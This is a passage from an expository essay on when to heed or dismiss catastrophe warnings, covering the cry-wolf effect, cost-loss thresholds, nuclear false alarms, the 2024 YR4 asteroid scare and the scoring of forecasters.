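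Laboratory experiments can establish causation, though with less at stake. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 participants managed a town's roads in a computer game. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised participants on when to salt, using a different threshold for each group, and 53% to 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms.

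Participants made worse decisions when the share of false alarms was very high. They also made worse decisions when it was very low, because the computer then missed too many freezing nights. Their average trust in the forecasts, on a six-point scale, ranged from 2.3 with the most false alarms to 2.8 with the fewest. Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% had no significant effect on how often they followed the advice or how well they decided. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes the overall effect as moderate.

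Telling participants the chance of freezing along with the advice helped much more. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from another such game, in which recommendations given without any stated uncertainty lost more influence after false alarms because they had sounded certain.

The evidence suggests that false alarms do some harm to later warnings, at least in some places, but it does not show that people stop listening. Even a small effect matters to whoever issues the warnings. Suppose each false alarm makes 1% of residents ignore the next true warning, and the disasters are equally severe. Even if warnings had no other drawbacks, a forecaster should then stay silent about any danger with less than about a 1% chance, because a warning would on average lose more lives later than it saved now. However, Lim and colleagues cite research in which both false alarms and missed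 disasters made people trust the American weather service less.

Forecasters have acted on this concern. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings, which reduced false alarms, but they also missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons saw merit in the change, given what he and Sutter had found.

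The cry-wolf effect is a reason to issue fewer or better-explained warnings, but not a reason for someone who receives a warning to ignore it. The harm comes from people dismissing a true warning, and a resident who quietly shelters in her cellar doesn't make her neighbours less likely to take shelter.

### Money and technology given up

Resources spent on one danger are not available for others. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, argues that governments can harm their citizens as much by overreacting as by underreacting. His examples of overreaction include the response to the Icelandic ash cloud of 2010 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. He cites estimates that the war on terror cost America $1.6 trillion or $4.4 trillion, and considers this spending out of proportion to the risk of terrorism and to what else the money could have bought. He expects that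 if governments answered every failure to act by demanding more warnings and earlier action, there would eventually be more warnings than anyone could take precautions against.

When a government has a fixed budget, a precaution can satisfy the cost-loss rule and still be a mistake if the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere. A government with 1,000 warnings and enough money to act on ten has to rank them, and a policy of heeding or dismissing every warning provides no ranking.

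The benefits lost to a false alarm are harder to notice than the money spent on it. Irradiating food kills insects and bacteria, and American regulators approved it for some foods in 1963. They withdrew permission for bacon in 1968, after studies in which animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and approved no further uses for many years. In 1981 the World Health Organization reviewed the evidence and found irradiated food safe. The US Department of Agriculture later estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Over twenty years that would be up to $1 billion, several times what the swine flu programme cost, but nobody can identify the people who fell ill because their chicken had not been irradiated.

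It is unclear how much of that loss regulators caused. Hansen and Tickner point out that many shoppers would not buy irradiated food even when it was legal, and that cleaner factories could prevent much of the same illness. They also doubt the claim by critics of precaution that fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island stopped the building of American reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Utilities had ordered only 11 reactors between 1975 and 1978, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Counting an abandoned technology as a loss from a false alarm requires evidence that people would otherwise have adopted it.

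Hansen and Tickner also argue that false alarms can have useful results. The swine flu programme led to a national system for monitoring disease and to research on Guillain-Barré syndrome, and the mistaken fear of corn blight led to research on the genetic diversity of crops. They say that saccharin's low price had discouraged companies from developing other sweeteners, and that restricting it gave them a reason to try.

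The saccharin example is the most convincing of these because it explains why companies would not have done the work without the alarm. Governments could have paid for disease monitoring without first vaccinating 45 million people. Money diverted by a false alarm might also have produced other discoveries, which Hansen and Tickner do not compare with the by-products. They add that regulators can quickly catch needless restrictions, but new approvals for irradiation took many years, and the warning label on saccharin lasted from 1977 until 2000. By-products offset some of the harm from a false alarm, but seldom enough to justify it.

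### When heeding the warning is the danger

A country can recover from a wasted vaccination programme or a lost sweetener, but it might not recover from acting on a false report of a nuclear attack. Defense One's *What the Hell Happened in Hawaii?* (2018) describes how an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning in 1979 to tell him that Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski had minutes to decide whether to tell the president, and nearly ordered bombers to prepare to retaliate before he realised the alert was probably false. American air defence staff had mistaken a training tape for a real attack.

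In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflected off clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

Disbelief was the safe response both times, so a person who dismissed every warning would have been right in both cases. But Petrov had reasons specific to the warning he received. He would have found it much harder to dismiss a warning of five hundred missiles confirmed by radar.

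These cases require a rule that allows for ruin on both sides. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is true, *a* the chance that heeding a false warning brings ruin, and *b* the chance that dismissing a true one does. Dismissing the warning carries a chance of ruin of *p* × *b*, and heeding it carries a chance of (1 − *p*) × *a*. Someone who wants to survive should therefore heed the warning only when

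*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, or equivalently *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The table gives the threshold when dismissing a true warning has a 10% chance of bringing ruin.

| Chance that heeding a false warning brings ruin (*a*) | Heed if the chance that the warning is true exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | about 1% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | about 83% |

The top row describes most of the precautions in this section, and in that row the choice depends on the ordinary costs. When *a* and *b* are equal, the threshold is 50%, so a person has the best chance of survival if she acts on whichever verdict is more likely to be right. This is the only case in which judging by accuracy and judging by survival always agree.

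The condition is strict when true warnings are rare. If one warning in 1,000 is true and dismissing it has a 50% chance of bringing ruin, heeding every warning is safer than dismissing every one only if *a*, the chance that a needless response itself brings ruin, is below about 1 in 2,000. People who propose drastic precautions against extinction therefore need to estimate *a* rather than assume it is zero.

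The formula also assumes that heeding a true warning prevents the ruin. If ruin still follows with probability *c*, the left side becomes *p* × (*b* − *c*). Launching missiles in response to an attack does not stop warheads already in flight, so for the country under attack *c* may be nearly as large as *b*. If survival were the only aim, retaliation would then be the wrong response even to a warning that was very probably true. Governments threaten retaliation to deter attacks, which is a reason to make the threat beforehand but not to believe a particular alarm.

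Both *a* and *c* depend on what people do about a warning. In January 2018, a state employee in Hawaii mistakenly sent residents a message telling them to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile. The state took 38 minutes to correct it. Taking shelter meant fear and a lost morning for a family in Honolulu, with almost no chance of ruin, so it made sense to go even if they suspected a mistake. If the president had launched missiles in response to the same message, he could have started a nuclear war. He could instead have asked military commanders whether their sensors had detected a launch. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can also wait for that answer, because it can still retaliate after the first warheads land.

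## Whether true warnings can be told from false ones

A president who receives a missile alert can ask what the sensors show before doing anything irreversible. Asking helps only if the answer would probably differ between a real attack and a false alarm. If nothing separates true warnings from false ones, every warning has the same chance of being true, so the best policy is to heed them all if that chance is above the cost-loss threshold and dismiss them all if it is below. Even slightly informative evidence makes it possible to check every warning with little effort and take drastic action only on the few that pass.

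### A cheap check before a costly response

Suppose 1,000 warnings arrive and one is true. A check costs 0.1 per warning and passes 80% of true warnings and 5% of false ones. Acting on a warning costs 10 and prevents the disaster if the warning is true. Missing a true warning costs 20,000.

Checking all the warnings costs 100. About 50 false warnings pass the check, and the true one passes four times out of five, so acting on those that pass costs about 508. The check misses the true warning one time in five, which adds an expected loss of 4,000.

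| Policy | Checks | Action | Expected loss from misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everything | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Heed everything | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check, then act on warnings that pass | 100 | 508 | 4,000 | 4,608 |

A warning that passes the check still has only about a 1 in 63 chance of being true, but action is worthwhile at any chance above 1 in 2,000. A warning that fails has about a 1 in 4,700 chance, so it is reasonable to drop it. Acting only on warnings that pass gives the right verdict on 95% of warnings, compared with 99.9% for dismissing them all, but the expected loss is less than a quarter as large.

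If a miss costs *M*, dismissing every warning costs *M* and checking first costs 607.5 + 0.2*M*, so dismissal is better when *M* is below about 759. Heeding every warning is better when *M* is above about 47,000, because the true warnings that fail the check then cost more than checking saves. Someone who accepts that a miss costs 20,000 could still defend dismissal by arguing that true warnings are rarer than 1 in 1,000, but fewer than about 1 in 27,000 would have to be true.

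A much less accurate check would still help. If it passed 40% of false warnings instead of 5%, the total would be about 8,100, still lower than under either blanket policy. But a check that passed 80% of true and false warnings alike would raise the total to 12,100. That is worse than heeding everything, because the check would reject a fifth of true warnings without being any better at rejecting false ones.

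The strictness of the check also matters. A more lenient check with the same discriminability would pass 95% of true warnings and 20% of false ones. It would produce four times as many false alarms but still lower the total to about 3,100.

Checking warnings also helps people who put survival first, provided that acting on a warning is safe. If each of the 1,000 warnings has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being true and missing any true warning means ruin, using the original check instead of dismissing them all raises the chance of survival from 37% to 82%.

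A quick check of a warning need not involve an expert. It could use one of the early features Mazur identified, such as whether the warning came from ordinary research at a recognised institution, or combine several of them in a fast-and-frugal tree.

### Searching for rare targets

Good evidence helps little when people have stopped expecting to find anything. Visual search experiments beginning with Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare, mainly because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. This shift is reasonable if misses and false alarms are equally bad. In that case, by the criterion formula, the evidence must be 99 times as strong when targets appear in 1% of images as when they appear in half. The shift does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with a bomb or a tumour.

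People are most likely to miss targets that are very rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of trials, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites high miss rates among professionals too, as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

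Psychologists have tried many remedies, and most have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven in 2007, including slowing searchers down and having them work in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of images in which targets were common and telling searchers afterwards whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. Other researchers used eye trackers to show people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, but this did not help.

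Some remedies change only the criterion, meaning how readily people raise an alarm. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, experimenters falsely told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of the cancers in a set of mammograms, when most people missed 20%. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms, but their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not reliably change. Explaining the task's medical importance also reduced misses. Paying people for finding targets helps too, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a target's frequency affected searchers more than the amount they earned for finding it.

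Planting known targets looks more promising. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays in which Ts were common and pointed out those Ts afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and rarely reported one that was not there. In a later experiment with two possible targets, planting targets raised detection from 68% to 76%. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at letters resembling the target that the researchers planted most often, rather than examining more letters.

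Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Mowshowitz's suggestion to secretly dump something foul-smelling by the volcano relies on the same idea.

Inattention may explain many of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare and common targets and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. If they are right, a bored watchman may need shorter shifts more than a lower threshold for raising the alarm.

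### Learning from experience

Choices between gambles show a related pattern. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, distinguishes choices based on a description, such as a weather forecast or a medicine leaflet, from choices based on personal experience, such as whether to back up a hard drive. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, researchers usually study the second kind by showing people two buttons on a screen, each of which draws from an unknown set of prizes or losses, and letting them learn what the buttons do by pressing them.

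People who are told the odds tend to give rare outcomes too much weight, while people who learn from experience tend to act as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are. When people choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the certain loss at first but switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback. The certain loss resembles an insurance premium, so switching is like cancelling a policy after a few years without a fire.

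Part of the explanation is luck in sampling. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has about a 70% chance of never seeing the large loss, and someone who never sees it is unlikely to give it the right weight. Fox and Hadar proposed in 2006 that such small samples account for the difference between choices based on description and choices based on experience. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* found less underweighting when the rare outcome was extreme, although rarity had a larger effect than extremity.

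The sampling problem also applies to catastrophe warnings. If one warning in 1,000 is true, someone who has heard 50 has a 95% chance of never having heard a true one. Her experience would then be the same as if no warning were ever true, so she needs records beyond her own memory.

The drift towards dismissing warnings applies best to people who handle alarms for a living, such as forecasters and officers at missile-warning stations, because they see many alarms and learn that nearly all were false. A newspaper reader usually has only a description of the danger, which may lead her to give it too much weight.

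Caruso and colleagues point out that experiments with feedback after every trial may exaggerate the effect of rarity for jobs where people seldom learn at once whether they were right. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, rarity made people more reluctant to report disease, but only when they received feedback. In some experiments without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes work by Levari and colleagues in which people started calling purple dots blue when blue dots became rare. People who look for catastrophes and rarely find one might likewise start counting smaller dangers as catastrophes, which is a fair concern for people who dismiss warnings to raise.

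The laboratory tasks were also easier because the searchers knew what a target looked like and could learn from a miss, which nobody can do after an extinction.

### An asteroid with a 3% chance of impact

Astronomers who look for dangerous asteroids avoid some of these problems by calculating the chance of an impact and increasing their response in stages. Borzych (2025) describes how this worked in a recent case in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA.

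A telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. Three centres, run by NASA, the European Space Agency and an Italian group, each calculated a chance of roughly 0.05% that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city or region. Two or three times a year, astronomers find an asteroid that reaches the first alert level, and further observations usually soon show that it is not a threat. This time the chance kept rising, passing 1% in late January and peaking on 18 February at 3.1% by NASA's calculation. Two days later it was below 1%, and the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025), issued on 24 February, put it at 0.004%.

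Better measurements of a harmless asteroid can at first make it look more dangerous. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long, and that the Earth covers 13,000 kilometres of it. If every point on the line is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 1%. If new measurements shorten the line to 430,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. As the line gets shorter still, the chance keeps rising while the Earth remains on it, and falls to almost zero once the Earth is outside it.

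ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes the rise and fall of the estimated impact probability as an expected pattern. On 4 February, IAWN (2025) had already forecast that the probability would probably drop below 0.1%, but could exceed 20% in the worst case. If a 3% estimate is sound, the asteroid will miss 97 times in 100, so the fall to zero does not show that the estimate was wrong.

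The response grew with the evidence.

| What astronomers find | What happens next |
|---|---|
| A possible new asteroid | Other telescopes confirm it and measure its path |
| A small but unusual chance of impact | The calculating centres alert NASA, and observers keep tracking it |
| A chance above 1%, for an object over 10 metres across | IAWN warns the United Nations and space agencies |
| A chance above 1% within 50 years, for an object over 50 metres across | Space agencies consider planning a mission to deflect it |

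2024 YR4 was probably large enough to meet the last condition, but on 5 February the agencies decided to wait until late April or early May before planning a mission. By then the asteroid would be too faint for ground telescopes, so the agencies would have nearly all the evidence they could get, and they expected to lose little time. Waiting had option value because more observations were already coming. It also carried a risk because the asteroid could not be observed from the ground again until 2028. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* thought deflecting or destroying the asteroid was "not infeasible" but would have left no room for error.

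The agencies published the asteroid's rising impact probability and told journalists that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. NASA declined to publish a map of where the asteroid might strike, because the map would have left out all the space through which it might pass safely. An amateur posted such a map anyway, and a newspaper redrew it to include countries not on the original. Borzych found that most coverage was accurate and judged the public messaging a success, though he worked for the agency he was reviewing.

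The three centres shared observations but used their own methods, so their agreement is more informative than agreement among experts who secretly follow the same rule. Their agreement protected against mistakes in calculation, but less well against errors in the observations.

The system also missed an early chance to measure the orbit precisely by radar while the asteroid was close. The last opportunity for the Goldstone radar in California was on 29 December, before NASA had confirmed that the object deserved special attention. The larger Arecibo radar, which collapsed in 2020, could have provided within about a week the data that other telescopes took months to gather. Earlier alerts would help, but they would also lead observers to track more asteroids that turn out to be harmless. NASA and its partners have since experimented with automatic alerts.

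After astronomers had concluded that asteroid 2024 YR4 posed no significant threat to the Earth, a small chance remained that it would hit the Moon. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) put that chance at 1.7%, and by June 2025 the estimate had risen to 4.3%. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, settled the question with the James Webb Space Telescope, two years before ground-based telescopes could have seen the asteroid again. It will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre and will not hit the Earth in the next 100 years.

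de Wit and colleagues expect new telescopes to find many more small asteroids that soon become too faint to follow from the ground. Astronomers may then have more warnings than they can check, even though each check works well.

### Warnings about new kinds of danger

Astronomers can screen asteroids because they understand gravity, have tracked many harmless objects, and can often take another measurement the next night. People judging a warning about a new technology or an unfamiliar disease may have none of these advantages.

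One difficulty is measuring how well a check tells true warnings from false ones. False warnings are plentiful, so people can soon learn how many of them pass. Learning how many true warnings pass takes longer if true warnings are rare. To show with 95% confidence that at least 80% of true warnings pass, people would need to try the check on 14 and see all 14 pass. If one warning in 1,000 is true, they would have to collect about 14,000 warnings to find that many.

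With the costs in the worked example, the check only has to catch more than about 53% of true warnings to be better than heeding every warning, and five successes out of five would be enough to show that it does. But all five cases would have to resemble the dangers people want to catch next, and a new kind of danger by definition has no similar past cases.

Experience with familiar dangers may not help with unfamiliar ones. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for either a T or an O, and in one version planted only one of the two letters. The students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Similarly, if a ruler tests vulcanologists only with the smell of sulphur, they may keep overlooking changes in the lava's colour. Finding letters on a screen is very different from predicting catastrophes, but a check built from past disasters could easily have the same weakness.

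A second check helps only if it can catch what the first one misses. Suppose every warning that fails the check in the worked example gets a second, equally good and independent check, and people act on any warning that passes either one. They would then catch 96% of true warnings, and the total would fall from about 4,600 to about 2,000. But if both checks look for signs of familiar dangers, a new danger may fail both, and the second check would add expense without adding protection. The second check would be better done by people who use different methods or know a different field.

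Warnings of new dangers can sometimes be screened. The threat to the ozone layer was new, but chemists could test an important part of that warning by measurement. People who warn of a new danger can make the warning easier to check by saying what early sign they expect and when, and by choosing a sign that would be unlikely if they were wrong. If they cannot name one, a listener has little to go on beyond the base rate for similar warnings and the cost of the proposed precaution.

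## How to score those who warn and those who dismiss

A listener who cannot check a warning may look at the record of the person giving it. People trust someone who predicted the last crisis, and they also trust someone who has correctly told them for years not to worry. Both records can mislead, because disasters are rare and people often decide which forecasts to examine only after they know what happened.

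### Judging forecasters after a disaster

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. Prosecutors tried six scientists and an official for failing to warn the public, and in 2012 a court convicted all seven of manslaughter. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the trial as an example of how the public usually judges forecasts. The dilemma is that if people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a good strategy, and an honest forecaster risks her reputation.

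They demonstrated this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster could know and a more variable part that nobody could. The perfect forecaster always predicted the knowable part. A second forecaster always predicted the long-run average. A third, the extremist, knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast, although outcomes had a standard deviation of only 1. The table gives each forecaster's average squared error, so lower is better.

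| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error over all cases is about ten times the perfect forecaster's, but he is more accurate on the largest outcomes. In most of those cases, the unknowable part happened to be large, so even the best forecast was too low. The outcomes average about 2.1, while the perfect forecaster's predictions for them average about 0.7 and the extremist's about 3.2, which is slightly closer. When most of the outcome is knowable, the perfect forecaster is more accurate on the extremes too, so the dilemma is worse for people who forecast earthquakes or recessions than for astronomers tracking an asteroid.

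Real forecasts show the same distortion. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of American inflation between 1985 and 2011. When they scored the models on only the tenth or so of quarters with the highest inflation, every model seemed worse at predicting the current quarter than one a year away.

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement, because people who often make extreme predictions are the most likely to get one right. They found that the economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey who best predicted extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives Denrell's example of a forecaster named Sohn, who had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two periods before his success.

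*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes an incentive to keep predicting disaster. Someone who predicts a financial crisis every year suffers no harm while the economy does well, and gets television interviews and book sales when a crisis comes.

Tichy also explains why looking only at quiet periods misleads in the opposite direction. If a supermarket checks its forecasts only for items that sold no units on a given day, it will find every forecast too high, because nobody predicts negative sales. In the same way, after a year without a disaster, everyone who gave disaster some chance looks too gloomy, and only someone who gave it none looks perfect. The rulers of Alexander's volcanic island made this mistake.

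In a 2022 forecasting tournament, individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that always predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports this result for the 38 questions whose answers are now known, out of 172 put to 169 experts and experienced forecasters. The Institute says the algorithm did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not occur.

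### Two scores for probabilities

A yes-or-no verdict hides how likely someone thinks a disaster is. A person who puts the chance at 1% and a person who puts it at 40% would both say "no" and get the same accuracy score. Forecasting researchers therefore ask for probabilities. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains the two most common ways to score them.

The *Brier score* is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 10% has a penalty of 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same forecast has a penalty of 2.30 if the event happens and 0.11 if it doesn't.

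Both scores are *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest penalty on average by stating the probability she believes. If the true probability is *p* and she says *q*, her expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

She can do nothing about the first term, and the second is zero only if *q* equals *p*.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near zero. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1. When an event happens, the logarithmic penalty is about 2.3 higher for each tenfold reduction in the probability the forecaster gave it, and it is infinite if she gave it a probability of zero. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so her total penalty depends on the probability she gave to the whole series of events. A single zero makes that probability zero, however good her other forecasts were, just as one fatal year reduced the bold lineage's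 geometric mean to zero.

Suppose each of four forecasters picks one probability and gives it to every one of 1,000 warnings. The table shows each forecaster's total penalty if none of the warnings is true and if exactly one is.

| Probability given to each warning | Brier, none true | Brier, one true | Logarithmic, none true | Logarithmic, one true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | infinite |
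| 1 in a million | almost 0 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 13.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1.080 | 10.1 | 14.6 |

A dismisser who gives every warning a probability of zero has the best Brier and logarithmic scores until a warning comes true. Even then, his Brier total is only 0.001 worse than that of a forecaster who gave the correct probability of 1 in 1,000, and it is better than that of a forecaster who said 1 in 100. His logarithmic penalty, however, becomes infinite, so he ranks last permanently. If he had said "one in a million" instead of "never", his penalty would have been slightly lower than that of the forecaster who said 1 in 100. The infinite penalty is therefore a strong argument against certainty but a weaker one against dismissal, since a dismisser can give a tiny probability and still ignore every warning.

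### Exaggerating small risks

Counting all cases equally removes the extremist's advantage, but it also makes skill at predicting rare events hard to see. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses at the common ones gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events except their frequency, but is moderately good at the common ones, gets a better (lower) score of about 0.1.

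Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this problem to tiny risks in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million risk. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second under the logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion under the Brier score.

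The two forecasters differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and even there the exaggeration barely raises the penalty. Averaged over all events, it adds about 0.000025 to the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 to the Brier score. Luck makes the score for a single forecast vary by about 0.3. The variation in the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting such small differences takes an enormous number of forecasts.

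Narayanan and Kapoor say that systematic exaggeration of such risks is "empirically undetectable", so they oppose using these estimates to set policy. But their two forecasters judge different sets of events, so luck affects each of them separately. If both judged the same events, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and luck on those would cancel out. On the same assumptions, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern risks below 1%, so a test limited to such risks could be much shorter. That is feasible for tornadoes or asteroids but not for human extinction, because nobody has 1,000 comparable cases with known outcomes.

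Computer simulations can supply the missing cases. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They saved a city, ran its future 1,000 times with different random events, and counted how often each event, such as a disaster, occurred. They then gave 24 AI models a written report on the city and asked for probabilities. On 940 questions about rare events, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but every model overestimated it, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30%. None scored as well as a constant forecast of 5%.

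Another game in the same study, about rival civilizations, showed that low forecasts are not necessarily skilful. Nine models did better on rare events than someone who used the frequencies from other games. These nine gave the lowest probabilities overall, which hurt their scores on questions about more common events. People who dismiss every warning would look skilful on rare events for the same reason. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simpler than the real world and that the models saw only part of each game's state, so some of the errors may reflect missing information.

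Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the scores encourage exaggeration, but they overstate the incentive. They reason that a forecaster who is unsure how small a risk is should choose the upper end of her range, because she loses little by guessing too high and may lose a great deal by guessing too low. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, however, her best expected score under a proper scoring rule comes from reporting the average, about 0.5%. This is much closer to the higher figure, but it is also the right number for calculating expected loss. It would be an exaggeration only if she gave the higher figure more weight than the evidence justified.

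### Correct forecasts and ruinous losses

A forecaster whose probabilities are accurate may still be a poor guide to action. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019), a trader tells his manager that the market will probably go up, and the manager is furious to find that the trader has bet on a fall. The bet makes sense, even though the trader thinks it will probably lose, because he expects any fall to be much larger than the likely rise.

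Taleb's mathematical argument concerns losses with a power-law tail, where the chance of losing more than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*^α. If α is greater than 1, the average size of the losses above a high threshold *K* is

*K* × α/(α − 1).

With α at 1.15, the fraction is about 7.7, so multiplying the threshold by the chance of passing it understates the expected loss from events beyond the threshold by a factor of about 7.7. For a bell curve, this factor approaches 1 as the threshold rises, so the mistake hardly matters at high thresholds.

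Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance that an epidemic will kill at least a million people. Multiplying those two numbers gives 10,000 expected deaths, but if deaths follow a power law with an exponent of 1.15, the expected number is about 77,000. Capping deaths at eight billion, roughly the world's population, lowers this to about 59,000, still nearly six times the simple estimate. Two epidemics with the same chance of killing at least a million people could therefore call for very different precautions.

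Taleb uses this to defend people who seem to overestimate rare dangers. He says that when psychologists ask about deaths from floods or botulism, people may not separate how likely an event is from how bad it would be. That may explain some high estimates, but it doesn't make them good probabilities. Someone who raises a probability estimate to allow for severity and then multiplies it by severity has counted severity twice.

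He also gives examples of correct predictions that ended in heavy losses. In 2007 Morgan Stanley set up trades to profit from a fall in property prices. Prices did fall, but the trades made money only if the fall was mild, and the bank lost $10 billion. In a simplified version of another case, a fund's daily profit is 1 unit minus the square of that day's price movement. The fund predicts that the average movement over a week will be below 1.

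| Daily movements | Average movement | Was the prediction right? | Fund's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 | Yes | +2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.71 | Yes | −18 |

Taleb prefers to judge people by their total gains and losses, and to stop counting if they are ruined. Someone who dismissed every warning and was right for a long time would get credit only for the precautions he avoided, and one disaster could cancel all of that credit. This standard would also count against someone who correctly predicted a disaster but took a precaution that did not work.

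A record of gains and losses takes much longer to interpret than a record of right and wrong calls. Taleb points out that an average that depends on a few enormous losses needs far more cases to settle than an average of yes-or-no results.

### Better scores, and events that happen at most once

The simplest remedy for the forecaster's dilemma is to group cases by forecast instead of by outcome. Tichy recommends collecting all the occasions on which someone gave a 10% chance and checking whether about a tenth of those events happened. This method counts the doomsayer's unfulfilled predictions too. Passing the test does not require skill, however, because someone who gave every warning the base rate would pass without reading any of them. The test also needs many cases in each group. If someone gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to an event that can happen only once, the group contains one case, and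 neither outcome would show whether the forecast was sound.

Multiplying the penalty whenever a disaster occurs gives disasters more weight in the score, but it also rewards forecasters for exaggerating the risk. If disasters count 100 times as much as other outcomes, a forecaster who believes the chance is 1% gets the best expected score by saying about 50%.

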